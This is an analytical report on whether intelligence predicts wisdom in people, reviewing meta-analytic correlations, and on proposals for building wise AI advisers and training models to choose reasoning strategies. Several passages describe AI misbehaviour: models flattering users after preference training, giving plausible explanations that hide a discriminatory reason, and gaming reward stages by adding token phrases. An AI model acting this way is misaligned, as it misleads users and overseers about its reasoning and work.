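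The scoring may even reward mistakes in some cases. Coders of wise reasoning give points for seeking compromise, so an American in 1850 could have earned points by looking for a middle way between slaveholders and abolitionists. Glück and colleagues illustrate value relativism with an idealised answer about couples who disagree over work and family. The speaker says that neither person in such a conflict is ever "right", which is a philosophical claim and is false for some marriages.

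Glück and Weststrate argue that behaviour can be wise even if it turns out badly, just as an aggressive act is still aggressive if it harms nobody. This is fair when the bad result comes from luck. But a doctor who acts on a false view of what she owes her patient hasn't been unlucky, and none of the tests can distinguish her from a doctor whose view is true.

Defenders of the tests can reply that people who weigh other viewpoints and doubt themselves should reach correct conclusions more often. The finding that intellectually humble people are better at telling true headlines from false ones offers some support. But psychologists could find that out only because they already knew which headlines were false, and nobody has a similar list of moral truths. Even without such a list, they could test for some errors, for example by checking whether high scorers contradict themselves less often,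 or notice a bad argument for a conclusion they like. None of the eight tests that Dong and colleagues reviewed checks for either.

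## Are more intelligent people wiser?

More intelligent people score slightly higher on some tests of wisdom. The best estimate comes from Dong and colleagues, who found 17 samples of people who had taken tests of both intelligence and wisdom. These yielded 56 correlations, since many studies used more than one test of each kind. The average correlation was 0.115, so the two shared about 1.3% of their variance.

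### Results for each test

That average combines tests with quite different results. The table gives each test's average correlation with intelligence, along with the 95% confidence interval.

| Measure of wisdom | Correlation with intelligence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All performance measures | 0.148 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| Berlin test | 0.224 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Bremen test | 0.078 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
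| Grossmann's task | 0.046 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| All self-report measures | 0.034 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Webster's questionnaire | 0.088 | −0.01 to 0.19 |
| Ardelt's questionnaire | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.19 |
| Levenson's questionnaire | −0.013 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| Situated Wise Reasoning Scale | −0.100 | −0.26 to 0.06 |

Of the seven individual tests, only the Berlin test has a correlation that differs reliably from zero.

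Dong and colleagues had predicted that performance measures would be more strongly linked to intelligence because, like intelligence tests, they show what people can do when they try hard. Someone who can see several sides of a quarrel when an interviewer asks may not make the effort at home.

This doesn't explain the result for Grossmann's task, which also asks people to think hard about a difficult case. The scoring may explain it. Two of the five Berlin criteria reward knowledge, such as what the law says about marriage at fifteen, and intelligent people tend to know more. Grossmann's coders give points for admitting ignorance or suggesting a compromise, and people can do either without knowing much.

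Intelligence may also help with Grossmann's task in a way that a simple correlation misses. In a study of about 200 Americans, Brienza and Grossmann found that, controlling for education, gender and answer length, people with higher crystallised intelligence reasoned more wisely about conflicts between individuals. But people with less education also reasoned more wisely about such conflicts, and they had much lower crystallised intelligence. Those who had never attended college scored 1.4 standard deviations below those with postgraduate degrees. These two tendencies work against each other, so the overall correlation could be close to zero even if higher crystallised intelligence is an advantage among people with the same schooling.

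Across all the wisdom tests, scores correlated more strongly with crystallised intelligence (0.213 on average) than with fluid intelligence (0.065). The crystallised tests covered vocabulary, practical knowledge and the ability to explain what two things have in common. The fluid tests included pattern puzzles, letter series and measures of mental speed. People who do well on crystallised tests have probably read and noticed a lot, which gives them more to say about a stranger's problems in a wisdom test.

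Tests that mix the two kinds of question correlated with wisdom at only 0.031, which is odd because one would expect a result between 0.065 and 0.213. The studies that used mixed tests may have differed in other ways, such as measuring wisdom with questionnaires. Dong and colleagues had too few studies to examine the type of wisdom test and the type of intelligence test together, so the 0.213 can't be taken as the correlation between crystallised intelligence and any particular wisdom test.

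Unpublished results don't seem to have distorted the average. About 41% of the correlations came from unpublished work, and they averaged 0.115, the same as the published ones. The small number of samples is a bigger concern, because the results varied more than chance would predict. Sampling error accounted for only 23% of the variation among the 56 correlations, and the rest reflects real differences between studies or between tests within a study.

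### How much is a correlation of 0.22?

The Berlin test has the strongest link with intelligence, and its correlation of 0.224 means that the two share 5% of their variance. Most people find such percentages hard to picture. A more concrete question is how often someone who is above average in intelligence is also above average on the Berlin test. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the answer is

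1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. For *r* = 0.224 this gives 0.5 + 0.226/3.142, or 57%. For the overall correlation of 0.115 it gives 54%. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

The formula can be derived from a graph. If both scores are measured in standard deviations from the average, a person with intelligence *x* has a wisdom score of *rx* + √(1 − *r*²)*e*, where *e* stands for everything that affects the score but is unrelated to intelligence. On a graph with *x* on the horizontal axis and *e* on the vertical axis, people form a round cloud that thins out equally in every direction. Those with above-average intelligence fill the right half, an angle of π. Those who are also above average in wisdom fill a wedge of that half with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(*r*), which is a quarter of the circle when *r* is zero and widens as the correlation rises. Dividing the wedge's angle by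 π gives the formula.

Large differences in intelligence matter more. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, and about 98% of people score lower. With a correlation of 0.224, the typical person with that IQ would score 0.45 standard deviations above average on the Berlin wisdom test. Of people with that IQ, 68% would score above average on the test, and almost a third would score below.

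### What else predicts wisdom scores?

The Berlin group looked for other predictors in a 1997 study that Baltes and Staudinger summarise. Participants took the wisdom interview and 14 other tests, which produced 33 scores. Four scores measured intelligence and 12 measured personality, such as openness to experience. The other 17 measured qualities that the researchers placed between the two, including creativity, social intelligence and thinking styles (how people prefer to use their abilities).

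Ten of the 33 scores predicted wisdom significantly, and together they accounted for 40% of its variance. No single score accounted for more than 18%. The researchers then measured how much each group of scores added to a prediction that already used the other two. Intelligence and personality each added 2%, and the border group added 15%. A further 9% was common to all three groups, so the analysis can't assign it to any one of them. The remaining 12% was presumably shared by pairs of groups.

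Intelligence explains at least 2% of the variation in wisdom. That figure is how much intelligence tests add once researchers know how creative people are and how they like to think. Intelligence may also explain some of the variation it shares with these traits, since intelligent people find ideas easy to handle and may therefore become more creative or more open to new experiences.

Two thinking styles were especially good predictors. People with a judicial style like to evaluate and compare, and people with a progressive style like to go beyond existing rules and can tolerate ambiguity. Both styles resemble qualities that the Berlin raters reward, so some of the 15% may come from measuring similar things twice. The 40% would probably be lower in a new group, because the researchers chose the ten best predictors using the same participants whose scores they were predicting.

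When the researchers added participants' scores on other wisdom problems to the 33 scores, they could account for another 19% of the variance. Random error can't explain this, since bad luck on one problem doesn't predict bad luck on the next. Something that none of the 14 tests measured must have affected how people did on all the problems. Baltes and Staudinger think it is wisdom, but it could also include other qualities, such as being at ease when talking to an interviewer.

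Experience may also matter, since profession was the best single predictor of wisdom-related performance in the Berlin group's work with clinical psychologists. But *What predicts wisdom-related performance?* describes a comparison of 36 female clinical psychologists with 54 highly educated women in other professions. These women probably differed less from one another in intelligence than people in the general population do, which would tend to weaken any correlation between intelligence and wisdom-related performance.

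### Are wise people better off than clever ones?

In *A route to well-being* (2013), Igor Grossmann and four colleagues tested whether wisdom and intelligence have different consequences, using a random sample of Americans. People who reasoned more wisely about social conflicts were more satisfied with life, had better relationships, brooded less and lived longer. These links remained after the researchers accounted for verbal ability, social and economic circumstances and several personality traits. Intelligence was not associated with well-being.

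Dong and colleagues later pooled the studies that used Grossmann's task and found that scores had an average correlation of −0.009 with happiness and life satisfaction, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.14. This makes the 2013 study's contrast between happy wise people and merely clever ones look less secure. The contrast may hold for the Americans in that sample but not for wise reasoners in general. The pooled result doesn't refute what the study found about relationships or length of life.

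### Is the true relationship stronger?

The correlation of 0.224 is probably too low, because random error in tests weakens correlations and some of the samples were narrow. Researchers can estimate both effects, but the estimates depend on their assumptions.

If the wisdom test has a reliability of 0.80 and the intelligence test 0.90, the usual correction for random error gives a correlation of 0.224/√(0.80 × 0.90), or 0.26. But Glück and colleagues found that two of the five Berlin criteria had barely acceptable reliability, and the same person may do better or worse on another problem or another day. A more pessimistic estimate might therefore use reliabilities of 0.50 for wisdom and 0.80 for intelligence, which raises the correlation to 0.35.

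A narrow sample requires a different correction. If intelligence varies *u* times as much in the whole population as in the sample, a correlation of *r* in the sample corresponds to *ru*/√(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)) in the population. Suppose the people in these studies varied only two-thirds as much in intelligence as the whole population, so that *u* is 1.5. The table shows the results of combining the corrections.

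| Assumptions | Correlation | Shared variance | Chance that someone above average in intelligence is above average in wisdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| Reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.26 | 7% | 59% |
| Reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.80 | 0.35 | 13% | 62% |
| Reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, narrow samples | 0.38 | 14% | 62% |
| Reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.80, narrow samples | 0.49 | 24% | 66% |

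The last row probably overestimates the correlation, because it combines two pessimistic guesses and not all the samples were narrow. The Berlin group's four studies of adults aged 20 to 89 included people from varied educational and economic backgrounds. Even if the row were right, three-quarters of the variance in wisdom would be unrelated to intelligence. The corrections also start from the test with the strongest link to intelligence. For Grossmann's task, correcting for reliabilities of only 0.30 for wisdom and 0.90 for intelligence would raise the correlation from 0.046 to just 0.09.

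A more awkward objection is that psychologists designed the tests to measure something other than intelligence. Leeman (2020), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Wisdom, Intelligence, Age, and Gender*, argues that researchers should keep measures of wisdom distinct from intelligence because wisdom helps people with life's existential challenges. Most researchers in the field agree. If someone had devised a wisdom test in the 1980s that correlated with IQ at 0.80, other psychologists would have called it another IQ test and lost interest. The low correlations between the surviving wisdom tests and IQ are therefore partly a result of selection.

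This objection has some force, but less than it first appears to. The Berlin group chose problems without an answer key because they thought wisdom was for such problems, not because of how the results would correlate with intelligence. They could still have found that intelligent people handle these problems far better than others, but they didn't. The objection does mean that the low correlation can't show that the everyday word "wise" refers to something almost unrelated to intelligence. The Austrians whom members of the public nominated as wise had larger vocabularies than the comparison group, which suggests that the everyday idea of wisdom includes some intelligence.

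The Berlin interview also has a bias in the other direction, because people have to express complicated thoughts aloud to a stranger, which is easier for those with large vocabularies. A quiet farmer whose neighbours all go to him for advice might score poorly. Part of the link between wisdom scores and crystallised intelligence may therefore come from fluency, and a test based on observed behaviour might show a weaker link.

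### Is some intelligence necessary?

Many researchers think that wisdom requires a certain amount of intelligence but that intelligence beyond that amount makes little difference. A correlation is a poor test of this because it assumes that each extra point of intelligence matters equally. If intelligence is necessary for wisdom, a graph with intelligence along the bottom and wisdom up the side should have an empty upper left corner, because nobody would have low intelligence and high wisdom. If intelligence were also sufficient, the lower right corner would be empty too, because all intelligent people would be wise.

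In the second study of *Intelligence and wisdom* (2022), Glück and Scherpf gave 155 people aged 23 to 90 four measures of wisdom and tests of fluid and crystallised intelligence. On the performance measures of wisdom, crystallised intelligence was necessary but not sufficient, and fluid intelligence may also have been necessary among the very old. Self-reported wisdom was unrelated to fluid intelligence but rose steadily with crystallised intelligence, with no sign of a threshold.

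The finding about very old people fits the Berlin group's comparison of wisdom scores with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Working memory declines through adulthood, while average wisdom scores stay level until about 75. People can evidently lose much of their mental speed and agility without giving worse answers to life problems. After 75, some may fall below the level they need to answer well.

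In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Dong, Weststrate and Fournier write that their earlier work suggests average intelligence is enough for wisdom and that more makes no difference. This strong claim is hard to test. If scores on the Berlin test rose with intelligence up to the average and then leveled off, they would have to rise by about 0.45 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intelligence below the average to produce an overall correlation of 0.224. The correlation would then be about 0.27 among people of below-average intelligence and zero among everyone else. Without a threshold, it would be about 0.14 in both groups.

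To distinguish a correlation of 0.14 from zero with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 400 people of above-average intelligence, more than twice Glück and Scherpf's entire second sample. Testing whether people with low intelligence are ever very wise also requires a large sample, because very wise people are rare. Even if intelligence and wisdom were unrelated, a sample of 155 would include, on average, fewer than one person who was more than one standard deviation below the mean in intelligence and more than two above it in wisdom. More than half of such samples would include nobody like this by chance. People plausibly need some intelligence to give wise answers, since they have to understand the problem and remember its details. But nobody has good evidence of where the threshold lies, or that intelligence stops helping above it.

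### Bias in intelligent people

Research on biased reasoning is a useful comparison because some biases have nothing to do with how wisdom is defined. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared university students with higher and lower scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. Several well-known biases, including myside bias and the sunk cost effect (persisting with something because one has already paid for it), were about as strong in both groups.

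Intelligence did help with other tasks. For example, students with higher scores were better at judging whether an argument was logically valid when its conclusion was hard to believe. Stanovich and West explain the difference partly by whether people notice that they need to think again. A logic problem makes that need obvious. Someone judging a policy that would benefit their own country may not notice it, and so may not use their ability to reason carefully.

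The same explanation could apply to wise reasoning. Considering an opponent's view of a quarrel doesn't take much intelligence, but people have to think of doing it. The comparison has limits, because university students vary less in ability than the general population, and myside bias is only one of the things that wise reasoning is supposed to prevent. Still, it makes the weak correlations between intelligence and wisdom less surprising. Such results aren't limited to tests without right answers, since intelligence also fails to protect people from some errors that researchers can clearly identify.

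### From people to machines

All these correlations compare different people, whereas the question of whether an AI system will become wiser as it becomes more capable is about change within one system. The two relationships can go in opposite directions. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but anyone who tries to type faster than usual makes more mistakes. Similarly, a correlation of 0.115 across people doesn't mean that making a system more intelligent will make it slightly wiser, or that it will make no difference.

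None of the studies included a person far more capable than any other human. A relationship that is weak between IQs of 80 and 140 could become much stronger, disappear or reverse beyond that range. Even within that range, researchers disagree about whether it levels off at an IQ of 100.

The people in these studies also had similar kinds of experience, whatever their intelligence. They had all grown up among other people, fallen out with some of them and lived with the consequences, though some learned more from this than others. By contrast, developers who make an AI system more capable may change its training text, its size and the behaviour they reward all at once. If the new system gives wiser answers than the old one, any of these changes could be the reason.

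The correlation between crystallised intelligence and wisdom in people, for example, could mislead us about machines. People with large vocabularies do better on the Berlin test, and a large language model has a larger vocabulary than any of them. But a person's vocabulary is also a sign of other things, such as curiosity, schooling and years of reading about other lives. If those are what help people give wise answers, the correlation is weak evidence about a system that acquired its vocabulary in another way.

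Studies of humans show that people can be very intelligent without being wise, at least as psychologists measure these traits. The correlation between intelligence and wisdom scores is 0.224, so many very intelligent people have below-average wisdom scores. Many still do after the most generous correction to that figure. This refutes the general claim that any mind intelligent enough to do well on an IQ test becomes wise. There could still be a higher level of intelligence at which wisdom always follows, but this evidence gives no reason to think so.

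## What would a wise machine be?

Samuel Johnson, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Grossmann and eight others have given the most detailed account so far of what a wise machine would do differently from one that is only intelligent. They describe how people handle problems that calculation can't settle, and propose that machines do the same.

### Earlier proposals

The idea of a wise machine is older than today's language models. After IBM's Watson computer beat human champions at a quiz, Allen and Wallach observed in *Wise machines?* (2011) that computers supply plenty of information but lack wisdom. They asked whether students who relied on such machines would get a worse education.

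In *Beyond artificial intelligence*, Jeste, Graham and colleagues (2020) set out what a system with "artificial wisdom" would need to do. It would learn from experience, correct itself, and behave compassionately, ethically and without bias. It would also recognise its users' emotions and help them regulate those emotions and make wise decisions. These requirements describe results and do not specify how a machine would achieve them.

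Philosophers have also debated whether artificial wisdom is possible in principle. One argument against it is that a wise agent must be able to deliberate about its final goal, not just the means to it, and an intelligent machine can't do this. On this view, artificial wisdom is impossible because any artificially wise system would still be an intelligent machine.

The weak premise is that machines can't deliberate about goals. A doctor whose goal is health deliberates about that goal when she decides what health means for a patient with three months to live. A language model can discuss the same question, though it is harder to tell whether the discussion would guide its actions. A machine that can rethink its goals, as this test for wisdom requires, can also reach mistaken conclusions about them.

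*Engineered wisdom for learning machines* (Karlan and Allen, 2022) focuses less on whether a machine could be wise than on how people could use machines wisely. It defines practical wisdom mainly as broad knowledge, understanding and skill, together with enough awareness of one's own limits and surroundings to plan around them. A professor who pontificates about subjects outside their field lacks this awareness. Karlan and Allen take no position on how much morality the definition should include.

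### Problems that calculation can't settle

Johnson and colleagues think wisdom exists to deal with intractable problems, meaning those that analytic techniques such as optimisation can't solve. They name seven things that can make a problem intractable. Some of the examples below are theirs, and this report adds others for illustration.

| Kind of problem | Why calculation fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
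| Incommensurable | The values at stake have no common scale | Siblings weighing money against their relationship |
| Transformative | The outcome may change what the person wants | Having a child |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list all the possible outcomes | Planning an election campaign |
| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start become large ones | Forecasting the weather a month ahead |
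| Nonstationary | The underlying process keeps changing | Predicting loan defaults as an economy changes |
| Out of distribution | The situation is far outside past experience | Treating a patient with baffling symptoms |
| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer would take too much computing | Playing chess perfectly |

Chess shows that this definition is too broad. A typical position has about 30 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, counting both sides, so there are about 30⁸⁰, or 10¹¹⁸, possible games. No computer could examine them all, but chess programs beat every human by searching a small fraction, and nobody calls these programs wise. Forecasters likewise cope with chaos by running many simulations from slightly different starting points.

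More data and computing power can reduce five of the seven kinds of difficulty, but they don't help much with incommensurable or transformative choices, because no amount of data can put money and a sister's friendship on one scale. These are also the choices where a capable system could most easily make a philosophical error. The health-budget system that counts only total happiness, for example, has in effect invented a common scale and optimised for it.

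### Strategies and how people manage them

Object-level strategies produce possible answers to the problem itself. Many are heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "prioritise family relationships". People also build stories about causes, as a political consultant does when he imagines that his candidate has lost and asks why, or use formal procedures, such as a medical risk score.

Heuristics sometimes do better than a full analysis. If a formula uses 15 measurements to predict patients' outcomes but is based on only 20 patients, it will partly reflect chance patterns in their records, a problem called overfitting. A rule using only two measurements may predict the next patient's outcome better. Johnson and colleagues think this makes heuristics useful in unfamiliar situations, though they also cite recent work that questions the usual preference for simple models.

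People have many such strategies, and the strategies conflict. "Look before you leap" is good advice, and so is "he who hesitates is lost", but nobody can follow both at once. A third proverb about when to use each would only add to the collection. In the theory, metacognition manages the collection by doing three jobs:

- Seeking inputs means getting the information a strategy needs. The consultant has to check that he has the relevant facts before he trusts his story.
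- Resolving conflicts means choosing between strategies that give different answers.
- Monitoring outcomes means checking that the answer makes sense. A mother who usually tells her children to compromise should think again if one of them is exploiting the other.

Six perspectival skills help with these jobs. Besides intellectual humility, they include scenario flexibility (considering different ways a situation could develop) and context adaptability (noticing how a case resembles or differs from others). The other three are seeking out other perspectives, deferring to someone with more expertise, and balancing conflicting interests.

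### The cardiologist

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the theory with Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. Suppose the patient's risk score indicates no danger and Daphne's instinct is to send him home, but she can't explain his symptoms. The colleague, who has treated the patient for years, suspects a reaction to a drug.

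Daphne first needs intellectual humility to recognise that her usual strategies don't fit the case. She then seeks another perspective by calling her colleague, who gives her new information and a new candidate answer. His answer conflicts with the risk score and with her instinct. Before choosing, she uses context adaptability to consider whether the patient's situation is so unusual that even her colleague's knowledge may not apply. She decides that his knowledge does apply and defers to him.

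The published example doesn't use the other two skills, but it could be extended to include them. Daphne could use scenario flexibility to ask what will happen to the patient if her colleague is wrong. If the patient dreaded the treatment her colleague preferred, she would have to balance the patient's view with her colleague's. And if the plan they settled on required ten times the normal dose of something, she should notice this when monitoring the outcome and stop.

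The example illustrates the mechanism well, but Daphne's problem is not very intractable. She lacks some facts, a colleague has them, and tests may soon show who was right. She can also judge his expertise by his past diagnoses. Someone deciding how much money a friendship is worth has no obvious expert to defer to, because nobody has a similar record of correct answers to that question. The case therefore doesn't show that the six skills lead to good answers where wisdom is most needed.

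### From people to AI

Most of the theory so far rests on research about people. For AI, Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that language models have rudimentary metacognition. The models can sort maths problems by the procedure needed to solve them and, on easier problems, tell whether a step went in the right direction. But they often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and they misjudge their own capabilities and the strength of their evidence. Much of this research dates from 2024 and 2025, so it describes models that developers have since replaced.

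These failures mostly concern ordinary metacognition, such as knowing whether an answer is right. Johnson and colleagues go further and call perspectival metacognition the weak link in today's AI, but the reason they give is that researchers have studied it less. A neglected skill isn't necessarily a missing one. They then argue by analogy that since these skills help people to act reliably, explain themselves and cooperate, AI systems that had them would do so too. (They also expect wise AI to be safer.)

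**Robustness.** A system can fail by giving very different outputs for similar inputs, by erring consistently in one direction, or by doing worse on unfamiliar inputs. Johnson and colleagues expect a wise AI to notice when it treats similar cases inconsistently, look for gaps in its training data, and lower its confidence in new situations. These methods seem able to fix the inconsistency and the misplaced confidence. Bias is harder to fix, because the system would have to examine its training data using judgement it got from the same data. Wiser reasoning also seems to do little to reduce bias in people, since those who reported it in Brienza and colleagues' study were at best slightly less biased.

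**Explainability.** The argument that better metacognition would improve AI's explanations depends on whether people can observe their own reasoning, which is unsettled. One view is that they can observe at least some of it, so a doctor who becomes less confident because she has noticed a gap in her knowledge can simply report the gap. If AI is similar, better metacognition should make its explanations more accurate. On the opposite view, which co-author Nick Chater defends in *The Mind Is Flat*, people infer the reasons for their actions afterwards, often wrongly. In that case, better metacognition could make AI's explanations more useful but not more accurate.

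Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning AI models write out is often not what produced their answers, but they argue that even an invented justification can be useful if it constrains later behaviour. For example, if a model's stated reason for refusing a loan is low income, a bank can check that the model applies the same standard to the next applicant. But if the real reason was the applicant's race, a plausible explanation about income could do harm, because a loan officer who was given no explanation might have reviewed the decision.

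**Cooperation.** To cooperate, people have to understand each other, judge which messages to believe and make promises that others can trust. They imagine themselves in the other person's place and keep track of who has been accurate before. Reputation, punishment, shame and guilt give them reasons to keep their word. Metacognition helps them choose among these methods, for instance when a usually accurate source has a conflict of interest. There is limited evidence that wise reasoning helps people cooperate, including the experiments with 40-cent contributions.

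AI systems may lack some of what makes these methods work. A human partner can't count on a machine to feel guilt, and the machine may overestimate what humans can do. Johnson and colleagues also suggest that serving the common good is often the best policy even for a selfish agent, because partners meet again and reputations spread. This holds only under certain conditions. Suppose two partners each gain 3 in every round in which they cooperate. One of them can cheat and gain 5, but cooperation then ends and both gain 1 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *p*, cooperating brings an average total of 3/(1 − *p*) and cheating brings 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating brings at least as much as cheating only if *p* is at least one half. A selfish system that deals with someone only once, or that nobody can punish, has no such reason to cooperate, however well it reasons.

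The analogy with people could also fail because machine wisdom might develop differently. Human metacognition largely serves to save mental effort, and many human biases may be side effects of this. An AI with far more computing power might rationally put much more effort into a decision. But computing costs money, and rules of thumb are useful whenever information is lacking, so Johnson and colleagues think the two kinds of wisdom might be quite similar.

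### Does wisdom require a life?

Some critics think machines can at best imitate wisdom. *Artificial intelligence and living wisdom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that wisdom is the ability of living intelligence to see a whole as more than its parts, through a body in contact with the world. An AI system works from already processed representations, so on this view it can't be wise.

Aristotle similarly argued that people learn to act wisely through experience and that nobody can write the ability down as rules. *Artificial consciousness* describes a research programme, based on this view, that tries to build robots that don't follow any one ethical theory. Such a robot would have to understand who is involved and what is at stake, improvise, and revise its behaviour afterwards. In one line of experiments, a robot talks to itself while it and a person set a dining table in a nursing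 home.

The point about rules is a good objection to a machine that works from a list of them, but language models learn from examples. The point about experience, which Ardelt also makes, is harder to answer, because a model that has learned from many accounts of divorce has never gone through a divorce. *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* similarly calls large AI models intelligent but describes them as tools that have accumulated a huge amount of encyclopedic knowledge.

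People tend to reason somewhat more wisely about other people's conflicts than about their own, so having nothing at stake can be an advantage for an adviser, though critics may argue that such an adviser can't be wise. A machine advising the girl who wants to leave home has no pride to defend, but it may lack a reason to care how things turn out for her. In Glück and Weststrate's model of wise behaviour, concern for others affects how well people use their knowledge and metacognition. If machines are similar, adding the six skills to a system without that concern might achieve little.

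*Artificial intelligence (AI) in psychotherapy* argues that empathy, compassion and other parts of wisdom are almost impossible to reproduce fully in something that isn't human. It also says that patients want the physical presence of a compassionate person, and that AI therapists struggle to criticise patients because developers train them to please users. Patients might well want a human therapist even if a machine's judgement were better, so their preference doesn't show that the machine lacks wisdom. Developers could also change the training that makes it hard for AI therapists to criticise patients.

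How much the dispute matters depends on what people want from the machine. Someone who wants comfort from another person can't get it from an imitation, but a hospital that wants sound decisions could accept an imitation if it also worked in unfamiliar cases. Critics can reasonably doubt that it would, because a system that has only learned what wise answers sound like may go wrong when it has no similar answer to draw on.

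### Wisdom in the whole system

Another objection is that the machine is the wrong place to look for wisdom. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. Karlan and Allen recount that the software tried several times to classify her but never recognised her as a pedestrian or tried to avoid her. The employee supervising the car had mostly been looking at her phone, because the car had been driving well. The official investigation also criticised Uber's safety culture. Karlan and Allen conclude that an algorithm can be as safe as its designers can make it and still belong to an unsafe system.

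They therefore look for practical wisdom at every stage. Designers should think about how a product might fail. Microsoft evidently didn't do this before it released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon posted racist messages. Companies shouldn't advertise an algorithm as safe when its safety depends on how people use it. A loan officer who knows that an algorithm may discriminate should review its rejections of minority applicants. Karlan told Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, that developers should also consider what a reactionary government might do with their technology.

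This fits the view of Baltes and Staudinger that wisdom is a collective product. But the crash is also an argument for building some of the wisdom into the machine, because an organisation that hands a decision to a machine can't step in on time without a warning from it. The supervisor looked up too late to avoid the woman. The software had been unable to identify consistently what was in front of the car, and a car designed to slow down in that situation might have saved the woman's life.

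### Advisers or agents?

Others would have AI advise people but not decide for them. Chris Leong's prize-winning essay *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* contrasts two forms of rapid self-improvement. In an intelligence explosion, an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable. In Leong's "wisdom explosion", people and AI systems make each other wiser, ideally across several cooperating organisations. Wiser people are better at telling good advice from bad and noticing which assumptions to question, so each gain should make the next one easier.

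Leong thinks this would be the safer path. Reckless developers are less likely to want wisdom, and because people remain part of the system, foolish people would make slower progress. The AI might also not need to be very powerful, since the wisest people aren't always the cleverest. The weak correlation between wisdom and intelligence in people offers some support for this, although it is little guide to how capable a machine would need to be. Leong concedes that OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, made it less likely that a weaker system would be enough. The process could also make people less wise, because those with poor judgement may choose advisers who confirm it. Leong accepts that a group would need some wisdom to begin with.

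Another argument for building AI advisers is that AI agents could be dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that nobody yet knows how to set an AI agent's goals to prevent unwanted behaviour, and that superhuman abilities would make such an agent dangerous. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that AI advisers with reliable, shared methods for finding the truth would identify threats to humanity's survival and help people agree on a response. But if everyone consulted the same adviser, they would also share its mistakes.

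*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* objects even to wise advisers. It treats wisdom as good intuition, which people can't fully explain. An AI's intuitions might become better than humans' and still not be reliable enough to trust blindly. The essay therefore recommends building AI systems that are extremely good at explicit reasoning and report it accurately. Its disagreement with Johnson and colleagues is partly about definitions, because they count a good deal of explicit reasoning as wisdom. The rest is about whether the best judgement can be put into words. If it can't, people will sometimes have to choose between advice they can check and advice that is more likely to be right.

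Johnson and colleagues expect AI to remain a collaborative tool at least in the medium term, which is hard to reconcile with their own observation that AI systems increasingly act as agents. The difference between an adviser and an agent also depends on what people do with the advice. If a manager approves every recommendation without reading it, the AI is acting as an agent even if its official role is to advise. Similarly, the supervisor in Tempe was officially in charge of the car, but the car was driving itself.

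### Losing the habit of judging

People who rely on a good adviser may stop judging for themselves. Johnson and colleagues leave two possibilities open: widespread use of wise AI could make people less wise, because they would leave it to monitor their thinking for them, or it could support their judgement as glasses support eyesight. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Practical Wisdom and Intelligent Machines*, a description of Allen's research project, likewise allows that interacting with machines could strengthen or weaken people's ability to act ethically.

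The Tempe crash shows how quickly attention can lapse when a machine usually does well, but a lapse of attention is different from a lasting loss of judgement. The form of the advice may matter, since a conversation followed by time to reflect helped people in the Berlin experiment. An AI adviser might have a similar effect if it asked the girl's parents what they thought she was afraid of and gave them time to think. Telling them what to do would give them less practice at judging for themselves.

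Karlan and Allen want engineers to build realistic workspaces where people can test a system's limits and make mistakes at low risk. Psychologists would then measure whether the skills people learn there carry over to real decisions. This practice would especially help people advised by a system that is nearly always right, because they would otherwise have few chances to learn to recognize its mistakes.

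## How could an AI model be trained or built to reason wisely?

Developers could try to teach a model the six perspectival skills as they teach it most things, by rewarding good answers. Johnson and colleagues argue that a model trained this way can learn to give the advice a wise person would give, in the same tone, without learning to reason as that person does. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number for how far its outputs are from what the developers want, and the loss depends on the outputs, not on the reasoning behind them.

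The imitation may fail in an unusual case. If human judges tend to reward advice that presents both sides of a quarrel, a model trained on their ratings will learn to present both sides, and may still do so when a woman writes that her husband has started hitting her. Judges can also reward the wrong thing. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) points out that people often reward agreement and reassurance more than correction, so a model trained on their preferences can learn to flatter.

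Rewarding outputs can still improve reasoning if good reasoning is the easiest way to earn the reward. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), researchers rewarded Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, for solving problems correctly. During training, its reasoning began to include questions followed by answers, and later shifts between conflicting perspectives, though the researchers had not rewarded these habits directly. The problems had right answers, so merely mentioning other perspectives would have earned nothing. When the reward depends on a judge's opinion, a model may be able to earn it more easily by sounding wise than by reasoning wisely.

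### Training a model to choose a strategy

Johnson and colleagues propose two training designs that reward the choice of strategy as well as the answer. Both can be tried on this message:

> My father has early dementia and lives alone. I think he should move into a care home. My brother thinks he should stay where he is. Which of us is right?

Suppose a panel of experts decides that the model should seek another perspective, because the message leaves out what the father wants. A good answer would ask about his wishes and explain how the advice depends on them.

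The first design has two stages. In the first, the model reads the message and names one of the six skills, earning a reward only if it names "perspective seeking". It also needs contrasting cases to learn when that skill applies. For example, if the message had said that the father wants to stay but a doctor thinks he can no longer live alone safely, the panel might have chosen "deferring to expertise". In the second stage, the trainers tell the model which skill to use and reward it for using that skill well.

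A model could game both stages. In the first, it could learn that messages about family quarrels usually call for "perspective seeking", without identifying whose perspective is missing. In the second, it could add "it's important to consider how your father feels" to the advice it would have given anyway.

In the second design, the model names a skill and gives an answer, and earns a reward only if both are right.

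| Skill named | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective seeking | Asks what the father wants | 1 |
| Perspective seeking | Recommends the care home | 0 |
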